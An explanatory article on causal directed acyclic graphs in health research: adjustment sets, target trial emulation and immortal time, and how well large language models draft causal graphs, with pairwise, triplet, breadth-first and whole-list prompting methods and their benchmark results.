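# Building causal graphs with large language models: what the models can draft and what still needs data and study design

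## What a causal graph says and what it is used for

A causal graph is a diagram of which things cause which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew such diagrams in the 1920s, and from the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others worked out exact rules for reasoning with them. Epidemiologists and social scientists now use them mainly to decide whether they can work out the effect of a drug, habit or policy from records of what happened to people, without an experiment. Drawing a good graph takes a lot of reading and argument, but large language models can now propose a graph in moments. How far anyone should rely on that proposal depends on what a person asserts by drawing each arrow.

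### Arrows and missing arrows

A causal graph is formally called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that every arrow has one direction. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself, which fits the fact that an effect cannot come before its cause. When two things influence each other over time, as pain and sleep do, the graph usually has a separate node for each occasion, such as pain on Monday, sleep on Monday night, and pain on Tuesday.

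In *Causal Diagrams*, Greenland and Pearl describe such diagrams as "compact summaries of qualitative assumptions". An arrow from exercise to heart attack means only that exercise may affect the risk of heart attack. It doesn't show how large the effect is or whether exercise raises or lowers the risk.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) explains that a missing arrow means one variable has no effect at all on the other, whereas an arrow allows an effect of any size, including a tiny one. In the health research they reviewed, the median graph had 12 nodes and 29 arrows. A graph with 12 nodes can have up to 66 arrows, so one with 29 leaves out 37, and somebody should be able to defend each omission. Tennant, Murray and colleagues recommend assuming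 an arrow between any two variables unless there is a reason to delete it.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Much of the vocabulary describes a variable's position relative to the treatment (the supposed cause under study) and the outcome. Most of the examples below come from Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. For example, income affects both what people eat and how much they exercise, so people who exercise little may also eat badly even if neither habit influences the other. Comparing only people with similar incomes, which researchers call adjusting for income or holding it fixed, removes the part of the association due to income.

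A *mediator* is a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome. For example, regular exercise lowers cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attack. An analyst who compares exercisers with non-exercisers at the same cholesterol level removes the benefit that comes through cholesterol, and so underestimates the effect of exercise.

A *collider* is a variable caused by two others, as weight is by diet and exercise. A collider causes no bias unless someone adjusts for it, which can create an association between unrelated causes. Suppose that two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and that a hospital admits everyone who has either disease and no one else. Of 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only the first, 90 have only the second, and 810 have neither. In the hospital, every patient without the first disease has the second, but only 10 of the 100 patients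 with the first disease do. A researcher who studied only inpatients would wrongly conclude that the first disease protects against the second.

Something similar happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tests went mostly to people ill enough to be in hospital and to healthcare workers, who were tested often because of their jobs. Among the tested, healthcare workers had severe disease less often than other people, so healthcare work appeared protective. Using a sample of tested people was enough to produce this pattern, even without adding a collider to a regression.

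A variable's name is not enough to determine which of these roles it has. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* (Poppe, Steen and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example the effect of a week of recommended exercise on older adults' working memory. In a dataset for that example, a column headed "sleep quality" could hold sleep quality from before that week, which can be a confounder, or from the night after it, which can be a mediator but not a confounder.

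### Paths and adjustment sets

A path is any route between two nodes along the arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Only an open path transmits association. At a mediator or common cause, a path is open unless the analyst holds that node fixed. At a collider, it is closed unless the analyst holds fixed the collider or something the collider affects. One closed point closes the whole path. A set of variables *d-separates* two nodes when it closes every path between them. The graph then implies that the two are unrelated among people who share the same values of those variables, which researchers can test with data.

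A *back-door path* is a path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow into the treatment. The treatment's effects travel only along arrows that leave it, so any association a back-door path transmits is spurious. As *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets* (2022) gives it, Pearl's back-door criterion requires that the chosen variables block every back-door path and that none of them be a descendant of the treatment, meaning something the treatment affects directly or through other variables. A set that meets both conditions is an *adjustment set*, and holding its members fixed removes the confounding. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) adds that both conditions are easy to check systematically, and that researchers can try several sets to find the one that costs least to measure.

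This is also why adjusting for every variable in the dataset is a poor rule, though Poppe and colleagues find the practice widespread. A long list of covariates may well include a mediator or a collider.

### A worked example

In an invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients. X is whether a patient gets the drug, Z is severity before treatment (1 for severe, 0 for mild), and Y is death. The graph has arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y, and from X to Y. Half of the patients are severely ill, and 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients get the drug. The deaths among 1,000 patients are as follows.

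| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 40 of 400 (0.10) | 5 of 100 (0.05) |
| Severe cases | 50 of 100 (0.50) | 180 of 400 (0.45) |
| All patients | 90 of 500 (0.18) | 185 of 500 (0.37) |

The drug lowers the risk of death by 0.05 in every row except the bottom one, which is the crude comparison. There, the death rate is 0.37 for treated patients and 0.18 for untreated patients, a difference of +0.19. The drug looks harmful in this comparison because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated.

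The only back-door path runs from X back to Z and on to Y. Holding Z fixed closes it, and the drug does not affect severity before treatment, so Z on its own is an adjustment set. The adjustment formula is

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

In words: take the death rate in each severity group, then average the rates using each group's share of the whole population.

- Everyone treated: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.25
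- Nobody treated: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.30

The adjusted difference is −0.05, opposite in sign to the crude difference of 0.19. Both comparisons average the same four death rates, but the crude one weights them by the mix of patients in each arm. This gives 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.37 for the treated and 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the untreated.

Reversals like this occur in real data. Glymour retells a 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments by Charig and colleagues. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones and 73.0% of large ones, while a newer, less invasive method cleared 86.7% and 68.8%. Yet the newer method had the higher overall rate, 82.6% to 78.0%, because doctors had tended to use it on small stones, which are easier to clear. Weighting the two stone sizes by their share of all 700 patients gives open surgery the higher rate, about 83% to 78%.

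### Observing, intervening and identifying

The symbol do(X = 1) in the formula marks the difference between finding X at a value and setting it there. In the example, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.37 is the death rate among patients whose doctors chose to treat them. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.25 is the death rate if somebody gave the drug to every patient. (The notation assumes that "giving the drug" is one definite action, which for treatments such as "losing weight" is far from obvious.)

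Intervening on X corresponds to deleting every arrow into X from the graph, because severity no longer influences who gets the drug. Without any intervention, the joint probability of severity, treatment and outcome is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, P(z) × P(x|z) × P(y|x,z). Intervening removes the middle factor, which describes the doctors' prescribing habits, and leaves P(z) × P(y|x,z). Summing this over the values of z gives the adjustment formula.

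An effect is *identifiable* when the distribution of the observed variables, together with the graph and its assumptions, is enough to compute it. In the example, the effect is identifiable if the hospital recorded severity. Otherwise the analyst has only the two crude rates, 0.37 and 0.18. A drug that saves five patients in a hundred would produce those rates, given how the doctors chose whom to treat. So would a drug that kills 19 in a hundred, if severity had no bearing on who got treated. Both situations fit the data exactly and are compatible with the graph, since an arrow allows an effect of any size. Recording the same variables for more patients would therefore not show which is true.

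*Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) notes that in some graphs an effect is identifiable even though no set of observed variables is a valid adjustment set. Such an effect can sometimes be identified using a well-placed mediator or, with further assumptions, an instrument (a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment).

### Knowledge, graph algebra and data

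Every causal estimate draws on knowledge of the world, graph algebra, and data. The arrows come from knowledge of the world. In the example, somebody knew that doctors prescribe the drug according to severity. Graph algebra uses the arrows to determine which variables to adjust for, here Z, and which formula to use. Its conclusions follow from the arrows whether or not the arrows are true. Data provide the numbers, here the four death rates and the share of severe cases, and can also test some of the arrows.

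A small change to the example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose the figures in the table stay the same, but Z is the patient's condition a week *after* treatment. The arrow between X and Z now points the other way, and Z is a mediator. If nothing else confounds the comparison, there is no back-door path to adjust for, and the crude difference of +0.19 is the drug's total effect. The drug makes patients sicker, and many of them die as a result. The figure of −0.05 now describes only the part of the effect that does not pass through the patient's later condition. The original graph supports prescribing the drug, but this one supports withdrawing it. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences (in this case none), so no independence test on these three columns can distinguish them. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the hospital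 recorded severity before or after treatment.

Poppe and colleagues divide the work into an identification phase and an estimation phase. Identification uses logic to determine whether, given the arrows, the effect follows from the distribution of the observed variables, regardless of sample size. Estimation uses statistics to get the death rates right from a limited number of patients. A larger dataset or a better regression improves the estimate but does not correct a wrong arrow.

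### How researchers build graphs by hand

The arrows have to come from people who know the subject, but there is little guidance on how to collect what they know. Poppe and colleagues screened 902 records and found 11 that gave advice on building a graph. These sources mostly agree on the early steps, which are to define the treatment and outcome precisely, add their common causes, and then add the common causes of every pair of variables already in the graph, including unmeasured causes. They differ on how to draw the arrows. Six add arrows one at a time wherever theory suggests an effect. Others draw every possible arrow and delete the ones they can rule out, which is more consistent with the point that leaving out an arrow is the stronger claim. None of the 11 described how to consult experts, and only one explained how to search the literature for a graph.

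*Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, by Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), describes a protocol for building a causal graph from published studies. Reviewers first draw a separate graph for each study, showing every variable the study controlled for as a confounder. They then examine each arrow in both directions, asking whether the cause comes before the effect, whether the link is plausible, whether any theory supports it, and finally whether the outcome would differ if everyone in the sample had been exposed rather than no one. They record their reasons in a decision log and merge the arrows they keep from all the studies into one graph.

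An imaginary study of how parents' past drinking affects teenagers' drinking controls for the teenager's sex and use of other substances, treating both as confounders. Teenage substance use cannot have caused drinking that parents did years earlier, so it is a mediator rather than a confounder, and controlling for it hides part of the effect. Sex is not a confounder either, because it has no causal link with the parents' past drinking in either direction.

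Bringing in experts takes much more time. For *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (2023), Mascaro, Wu and colleagues began with a literature review and a survey of 100 questions. They then held seven two-hour group workshops, in which a modeller asked, usually one variable at a time, what causes it and what it causes. They followed these with 15 meetings, mostly with experts who had not worked on the model under discussion. In all, 35 experts gave 126 hours. None of the team's four initial submodels kept its original form, and the team published two graphs.

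Smaller projects follow a similar course. For *Central venous catheter infections*, Schults, Wu and colleagues (2025) drafted a graph from the literature, interviewed 11 clinicians for about 45 minutes each, and held a workshop with 17 participants. The final graph had 30 variables and came with a dictionary recording the assumption behind each arrow. *Building causal models in pain research* reconciles three graphs, one drawn from published studies, one from researchers and one from people living with chronic pain.

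### What reviews of published graphs found

Few published graphs show signs of this much work. Tennant and colleagues examined 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using a graph. Of these, 62% made a graph available, and 21% stated which effect they were trying to estimate. Only eight of the 144 articles with an available graph cited support for any of its arrows. None of the 234 reported checking its graph against its data.

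More recent work in stronger journals looks only somewhat better. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) studied 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Eleven cited published evidence for their arrows, 11 reported any expert involvement, and three included a collider. In 54% of cases, the researchers adjusted for a different set of variables than their own graph called for. Some left out confounders, usually because the data were missing, while others added variables the graph gave no reason to include. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* (Watson, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) scored 19 studies of surgical patients against the protocol by Ferguson and colleagues. None documented mapping earlier studies into graphs, and only three both drew and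 discussed their unmeasured variables.

These reviews mostly measure reporting. A graph without citations may still be right, and Tennant and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any graph was plausible. They consider citations for included arrows arguably unnecessary and would rather see the omitted arrows justified. Deng and Du, who count uncited arrows as a gap, did not examine whether the mismatched adjustments changed any study's estimate. The mismatches are still the most worrying finding, because an analyst whose adjustments don't match the graph can't use that graph to justify interpreting the result as a causal effect.

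The work required probably explains part of the neglect. Ferguson and colleagues' protocol is labour-intensive, and few teams can get 126 hours of specialists' time. Mascaro and colleagues found that bringing a rough template, prepared from the literature, sped up their workshops because the experts could criticise it instead of starting from a blank page. A language model can produce such a template in a few minutes, with a stated reason for each arrow, but the experts would still need time to criticise it.

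## Stating the causal question before drawing the graph

A graph is right or wrong only for a particular question. In the example of the drug for severe illness, when one measurement was moved from before treatment to a week after, the variable changed from a confounder to a mediator, which reversed the advice on whether to adjust for it. Changing the comparison, the outcome or the population can alter the graph just as much.

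In a study of whether semaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes, prevents heart attacks and strokes, the confounders depend on the comparison group. If that group takes no diabetes drug, the severity of the diabetes is a strong confounder, because doctors give semaglutide to sicker patients and severe diabetes damages the arteries. If the group takes tirzepatide, a newer drug, both groups have diabetes severe enough for such a drug. The main confounders are then factors that influence which of the two a doctor prescribes and also affect the heart, such as a past heart attack. Past heart attacks can't be a confounder if the study admits only people with no history of heart disease, and they probably don't matter if the outcome is nausea. Weight before the first injection may be a confounder, but weight six months later is a mediator, since both drugs reduce it.

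The exact quantity a study aims to estimate is its *estimand*. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, complain that medical researchers sometimes put a vague question through elaborate statistics and get a precise answer, such as a hazard ratio of 0.73 (a ratio of event rates in two groups), without knowing what decision it could inform. An estimand for the semaglutide question could be the difference between two five-year risks of heart attack or stroke:

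$$P(Y=1 \mid do(\text{semaglutide})) - P(Y=1 \mid do(\text{tirzepatide}))$$

Both risks refer to the same group of eligible patients. The expression has no definite meaning until somebody spells out what each *do* involves.

### One label, several interventions

The standard problem case is "the effect of obesity". People can reach a normal weight through diet, surgery or illness. In an invented example, 6% of people who stay obese die within ten years, compared with 4% of those who reach a normal weight by dieting and 9% of those who reach it by surgery. In a town where 80% of the people who lost weight dieted and 20% had surgery, 5% of them die, so losing weight appears to reduce deaths. If the proportions are reversed, 8% die, and losing weight appears to increase deaths. A normal weight has no single effect here, because the death rate depends on how people reached that weight.

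The assumption that fails here is *consistency*. It requires that if a person actually received treatment x, the outcome we observe is the one that person would have had if somebody had set the treatment to x:

$$\text{if } X = x, \text{ then } Y = Y_x$$

Y_x is the person's outcome under do(X = x). When x is "normal weight" and the person could reach it by diet or surgery, Y_x has no single value. Hernán and Taubman made this argument in *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008) against a body of observational research that reported a strong effect of obesity on mortality.

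Judea Pearl objected on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), and again in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018). In his framework, consistency is a theorem that follows from the definition of an intervention, and the harms of surgery are side effects of surgery, not of weight. A graph drawn this way has an arrow from surgery directly to death as well as a path from surgery through weight to death, so the arrow from weight to death represents the effect of weight alone. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes the continuing debate among philosophers over which interventions count as well defined. Most studies can avoid the dispute by using a diet, drug or operation as the treatment node. People can change their weight only through some such means, and a patient or health service needs to know the effect of the one being considered.

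Drug names can be vague too. "Semaglutide therapy" leaves out the dose, the rules for changing it and the reasons for stopping.

### The target trial protocol

A good way to remove vagueness is to write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question and imitate that trial as closely as possible with existing records. Epidemiologists call the imagined trial the *target trial*. The table lists its components for the semaglutide question. The two strategies come from Hernán and colleagues, and the remaining choices are illustrative.

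| Component | Choice | Consequence for the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with type 2 diabetes, no past cardiovascular disease, neither drug in the previous year | Past cardiovascular disease does not vary, so it cannot confound |
| Treatment strategies | Start semaglutide, or start tirzepatide; adjust the dose every three months by set rules; stop or switch for serious side effects or lack of effect | The treatment node has two definite values |
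| Assignment | Random in the trial; by first prescription in the records | Anything that sways the prescription and affects the outcome is a confounder |
| Start and end of follow-up | From the first prescription until the outcome, death, loss of contact or five years | Variables that the drug can change after that day are not confounders of the first prescription |
| Outcome | First heart attack or stroke | The graph needs the causes of these events |
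| Causal contrast | Difference in five-year risk between starting one drug and starting the other | Later reasons for stopping are not confounders |

The last row of the table specifies the effect of *assignment*, which compares what would happen if everyone started one drug or the other, whatever they did afterwards. A serious alternative is the *per-protocol effect*, which compares what would happen if everyone followed their strategy throughout. Hernán and colleagues stress that this is not the effect among the people who happened to follow their strategy, who may differ from the rest in many ways. They also show why the strategy has to specify acceptable reasons for stopping. A patient who stops semaglutide because of a serious side effect has followed the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. The graph for a per-protocol effect needs to include the reasons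 for departing from the protocol at every point where patients could do so.

Researchers also need to decide how to count deaths from other causes. One common choice is to count a patient who dies of cancer in year two as never having had a heart attack, but this would make a drug that killed people early appear to prevent heart attacks.

Researchers have shorter templates, notably PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome). Hernán and colleagues consider PICO useful for starting a conversation but not detailed enough to define an estimand, because it doesn't specify the causal contrast. Asking a language model for a study's PICO will therefore produce an incomplete question even if every entry is correct.

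### When the clocks don't match

In a randomised trial, a patient is found eligible, gets a treatment and starts to be at risk of the outcome, all at the same moment. In patient records, these events can easily happen at different times. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (2026) discusses the standard example, a stem cell transplant from a donor. Patients wait months for a transplant, so those who get one must have survived the wait, which epidemiologists call *immortal time*.

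Suppose that 1,000 patients enter at diagnosis and that the transplant has no effect. In the first six months, 200 die. Then 400 of the 800 survivors, chosen at random, get a transplant. Over the following years a quarter of each group dies, 100 with a transplant and 100 without. An analyst who compares patients who *ever* had a transplant with those who never did finds 100 deaths among 400 (25%) and 300 deaths among 600 (50%), so a transplant that does nothing appears to halve mortality.

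No adjustment set can remove this gap. The transplant patients were chosen at random, so the example has no confounder, and an analyst who adjusted for age, sex and everything else known at diagnosis would still find it. Adjustment works by closing paths that run through other variables. Here, early death determines which group a patient falls into, so an arrow runs from the outcome back to the treatment. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) describes this relationship as circular, and a causal graph cannot contain a cycle.

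The same thing happens when researchers compare treatment lengths. Only people who survive five years can take a drug for five years. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) sets up a case in which two and five years of treatment have the same effect on survival. Grouping patients by how long they took the drug still makes five years look better.

Changing the study design fixes this. If follow-up in the transplant example starts at six months and includes only people still alive, each group has 100 deaths among 400 patients, but the result applies only to people who survive six months. Another option is to treat each moment when treatment could begin as the start of a new small trial. Ahsen, Kittani and colleagues did this for steroids and COVID-19 in *Leveraging Generative AI for Interpretable Clinical Decision Making Through Causal Graphs*, turning the records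 of 2,074 hospital patients into daily cohorts. A patient who got steroids on day 2 counts as untreated in the cohorts for days 0 and 1, and as treated in the cohort for day 2.

### One node for each time point

Once the protocol has a starting time and a schedule, the variables need dates too. Under the semaglutide protocol, a doctor reviews the dose every three months. Blood sugar at month 3 is an effect of the first dose and a cause of the second, and high blood sugar also damages the arteries. Dose and blood sugar influence each other, as pain and sleep do, so each needs a separate node for every review:

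dose at month 0 → blood sugar at month 3 → dose at month 3

Blood sugar at month 3 is therefore a mediator for the first dose and a confounder for the second. Adjusting for it removes part of the first dose's effect from the estimate, but not adjusting leaves the second dose's effect confounded. An ordinary regression can't correctly estimate the effect of a strategy that covers both doses, with or without the adjustment.

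Weighting can account for patients who leave the strategy if the records include the reasons for each decision. At each review, the analyst estimates the probability that a patient with that history would stay on the strategy. Those who stay stand in for similar patients who left. If patients with a certain history had a 0.8 chance of staying at the first review and 0.5 at the second, each one who remains counts as 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 patients.

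The data need the same layout as the graph, with one row per person per interval. Noma (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE*, warns that software cannot correct a dataset whose time order is wrong. The order within an interval also matters. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* examines a popular method that copies each patient into every strategy their record still fits and drops a copy when the record no longer fits its strategy. This method can give biased results when treatment comes before the outcome in the same interval. If a patient started a drug and had a stroke in March, a monthly graph needs a rule for which came first.

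### What a language model can add

Language models can quickly draft much of this. Given "does obesity shorten life?", a model can list diet, exercise, drugs, surgery and illness as different ways a person's weight can fall. It can fill in a protocol table and split "blood sugar" into one measurement before the first prescription and one at each review. A specialist can then check each entry.

Researchers have hardly tested how well models can turn a vague question into a precise causal one. The closest study, *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues, 2026), compared models' answers with experts' on 46 protocols for drug studies. It covered nine points, including the starting date, eligibility, exposure, follow-up and covariates. GPT-4o, prompted to work through smaller questions in order, had a median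 score of 4 out of 5 on eight of the nine points for one group of European protocols. Its scores for another European group were lower, especially on outcomes and follow-up. All the models were poor at matching drugs and diagnoses to medical codes, with 28.6% agreement at best. Models newer than GPT-4o may well do better. The bigger limitation is that 33 of the 46 protocols asked how people use drugs or how common a disease is, not about effects.

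Other tests start from a question already stated. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions, each with a dataset and a description of the variables. The model named the right estimand in 74.7% of cases and got the whole specification right, including treatment, outcome and controls, in 37.9%. The first figure probably understates its accuracy. Of the 44 wrong estimands, 28 came from studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff, where the model called the effect "local" and the answer key had "conditional". Many economists would accept either word. The model also left out necessary controls in 42 cases, which is harder to excuse.

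In *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), nine models had to commit to a design before seeing any data. Of 187 designs, 47 had at least one critical error, such as misreading an estimand explicitly stated in the brief. That share depends heavily on the marking rules, because the team discarded hundreds of initial objections about points the brief had left open. The team also says it did not test problem formulation.

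Language models are weak on timing even when the study design is already written down. In *From study design to executable code* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues asked eight models to turn the methods text of 30 published studies into structured settings. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, but in the 15 studies written outside the research network whose format the models had to use, accuracy on the follow-up window ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, depending on the model. A reviewer with little time should check the dates first, since an error there can produce immortal time.

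However good the model's draft is, people still have to decide which contrast the decision-maker needs. A health service choosing a default drug may want the effect of starting it, while a patient who intends to persist may care more about the per-protocol effect. A model can set out both, but the choice depends on who will use the answer and for what. Matthay, Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Causal Research in Epidemiology*, likewise assign the research question to the investigator.

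The other is what the data recorded. US regulators approved tirzepatide only in 2022, so no hospital's routine records yet contain the five years of follow-up in the table. Local details are harder to guess. A hospital may store orders for a drug separately from the doses nurses actually gave, and a query that uses the wrong table will still run. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualTrialHarness*, gave an AI agent finished protocols and asked it to build the patient groups from three complicated simulated databases. The agent got none of 144 attempts completely right when it had only a description of the tables, but got 137 right with written local procedures, each given at the stage where it applied.

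Investigators therefore often revise the question once they see the records. Stensrud (2026), in *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations*, gives the example of a lung cancer study whose data don't record how well patients could function day to day, which doctors use to choose a treatment. Switching to another comparison solely because it has better records does no statistical harm, but choosing among versions by looking at their results does. In one of his simulations, an investigator tries 16 equally valid analyses and reports the one with the smallest standard error, and the 95% confidence interval then contains the true value only 93.4% of the time. In another, the investigator chooses between a full model and a biased simpler one, and the interval contains the true value 90.1% of the time. An AI agent can try far more versions than a person would.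 Stensrud recommends settling the protocol on a random 10–20% of the patients, which he thinks is enough in studies of more than 1,000 people, and estimating the effect only in the rest.

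## Asking a language model for a draft graph

A written protocol yields a list of dated variables, and someone must then decide which pairs to connect with arrows. A *draft graph* is a graph proposed by a language model that nobody has yet checked with experts or against data. The same model can return far too many arrows or far too few, depending on whether the request covers two variables at a time or the whole list.

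### One question per pair

The oldest method asks about the variables two at a time. Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, tested it with GPT-3, a model from 2020, on four small medical graphs. For every ordered pair, they had the model score two statements, one implying an arrow ("X increases the risk of developing Y") and one implying no arrow, and kept whichever scored higher. Small changes in wording changed the answers. Adding "According to medical doctors" at the start raised accuracy from 0.75 to 1.00 on the cancer graph and cut it from 0.67 to 0.33 on the diabetes graph.

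Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues later used a multiple-choice question, which Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*. The model reads descriptions of two variables, A and B, and picks the most likely of three options: changing A changes B, changing B changes A, or the two have no causal relationship. One question covers both directions, so *n* variables take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions, or 55 for 11 variables and 1,953 for 63. The largest graph Kıcıman and colleagues tried had 12 variables, which takes 66 questions.

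### Why pairs give too many arrows

Asking "Does A cause B?" about each pair of variables can add extra arrows to a causal graph, because the correct answer is also yes when A affects B only through another variable. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a chain from smoking to lung damage to respiratory disease. Smoking does cause respiratory disease, so an expert who answers all three pair questions correctly produces three arrows where the graph has two. The extra arrow, from smoking to respiratory disease, would mean that smoking still causes the disease when lung damage is held fixed.

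They also give a formula for how many false arrows a perfect expert would add:

$$\sum_i \big(|de(X_i)| - |ch(X_i)|\big)$$

Here *de* is the set of variables that X_i affects directly or through others, and *ch* is the set it affects directly. A chain of five variables has four arrows, but all ten of its pairs have a causal relationship, so correct answers about every pair give ten arrows and a precision of 0.4.

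Whether an arrow is direct also depends on which other variables are on the list. If the study has no variable for lung damage, the arrow from smoking to respiratory disease is correct. The survey *Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) makes the same point. A question that names only two variables therefore leaves out information that a person or a model would need to answer it.

A model's ordinary mistakes add many false arrows, because most pairs of variables in a causal graph have no arrow between them. Sachs, a standard test dataset on 11 signalling molecules in immune cells, has a reference graph with arrows for 19 of its 110 ordered pairs, which leaves 91 without one. A model that accepted 90% of the true arrows and 20% of the false ones would draft a graph with about 17 true arrows and 18 false ones.

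- True arrows accepted: 0.9 × 19 = 17.1
- False arrows accepted: 0.2 × 91 = 18.2
- Precision: 17.1 / (17.1 + 18.2) ≈ 0.48

More than half of the arrows in the draft would be wrong, even though the model judges most pairs correctly. The share of wrong arrows usually grows with the size of the graph, because larger graphs are usually sparser. With 63 variables and, say, 126 true arrows, the same model would accept about 113 true arrows and 756 false ones, for a precision of 0.13.

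Jiralerspong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the causal relation between each pair of variables in Asia, a textbook graph about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. The model drew arrows for 20 of the 28 pairs, and seven of those arrows were correct.

Separate answers may also contradict one another. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a 20-variable graph of heart disease in newborns, one pair of variables at a time, the answers formed more than 10,000 loops. Three volunteers without training in causality also produced loops, three on average, when they answered pair questions about a version of the Asia graph.

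### Asking only for the order

Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking only for a *causal order*, a list in which every cause comes before its effects. Smoking comes before respiratory disease whether it acts directly or through lung damage, so the order doesn't depend on the distinction between direct and indirect causes that spoils the pair question.

A causal order of the variables is enough to choose an adjustment set if the list contains every common cause. The analyst adjusts for every variable that comes before the treatment. This set closes every back-door path because it includes all the treatment's direct causes, and it contains none of the treatment's effects.

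This rule adjusts for more variables than necessary. It includes variables that influence only the treatment, which makes the estimate less precise. An order also rules out only backward arrows. Every pair of variables could still be connected by an arrow, so the order implies no independences that researchers could test in the data.

To get the order, Vashishtha and colleagues ask about three variables at a time:

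1. List every possible trio of variables.
2. Have the model draw a small graph without loops for each trio.
3. For each pair, take a majority vote over all the trios that contain it, and send ties to a stronger model.
4. Remove any remaining loops by deleting the arrows on which the votes were most divided, and read off the order.

When GPT-3.5 was asked about two variables at a time, its draft of the newborn heart graph had 177 errors (missing, extra or reversed arrows) and more than 3,000 loops. Asking about three variables at a time produced 28 errors and no loops, and the resulting order of variables reversed only one true arrow.

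Trios can still make poor graphs even when the model answers every one correctly. Suppose A affects C only through B, in a list of 11 variables. Nine trios contain both A and C, but only one of them contains B. In the other eight, the correct answer includes an arrow from A to C, so the vote for a false arrow in the full graph is eight to one. On the version of Asia with seven variables and eight arrows, the graph built from GPT-3.5's trios had only one arrow out of order but 11 errors overall.

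### Showing the model the whole list

The other response is to give the model the information that the pair question leaves out. Jiralerspong and colleagues do this with a breadth-first search, which starts from the root causes and works outwards:

1. Give the model descriptions of all the variables and ask which ones no other variable affects. These go into a queue.
2. Take the first variable in the queue, show the model the arrows drawn so far, and ask which variables this one causes.
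3. Before adding each arrow, check by program whether it would close a loop. If so, leave it out.
4. Add any newly named variables to the queue, and repeat until the queue is empty.

This method takes one call to find the roots and about one more per variable, or 12 calls for 11 variables. The paper's largest graph, which covers 221 variables related to nerve pain, takes a couple of hundred calls instead of 24,310 questions about pairs of variables.

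On Asia, GPT-4 proposed seven arrows this way, all correct. The pair questions found the same number of true arrows but also 13 false ones. The newborn heart graph has 25 arrows, and 12 of the 27 that GPT-4 proposed were correct. The nerve-pain graph has 770, and 193 of the 331 proposed were correct. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because the team tried four settings for the randomness of the model's answers and reported the best. Asia is also so well known that models may have memorised it.

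*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) notes that breadth-first search commits to each expansion. When two arrows conflict, the loop check keeps whichever came first, even if the later one is right. The search also never visits a variable that the model names neither as a root nor as an effect, so the graph omits that variable's own effects. Users should compare the finished graph with the original list to find any variables the search missed.

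The simplest approach is to list all the variables in one prompt and ask for all the arrows. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a typical example. Its prompt also names the field and limits the answer to direct relationships. For each arrow, the model returns one probability that the relationship exists and another that it runs in the stated direction.

In *CausalGraphBench*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) compared these methods on 35 published graphs, giving each method the same description of the topic and variables. The table shows GPT-4o's errors on graphs of up to ten variables, the only ones small enough to test with every method.

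| Method | False arrows per true arrow | Missed arrows per true arrow |
|---|---|---|
| One question per pair | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| One question per trio | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| Breadth-first | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| One prompt for the whole graph | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| One prompt, then a second asking the model to remove wrong arrows | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Three simulated experts who vote | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Asking the model about two or three variables at a time misses few arrows but adds so many false ones that these methods have the highest total error. Babakov and colleagues think such questions lead the model to exaggerate the link between the variables. They found no significant difference between the one-prompt method and the more elaborate methods that also show the model every variable. Their version of the pair method was basic, and they tested only GPT-4o and two Llama models, so better pair prompts or stronger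 models could narrow the gap between the pair method and the others.

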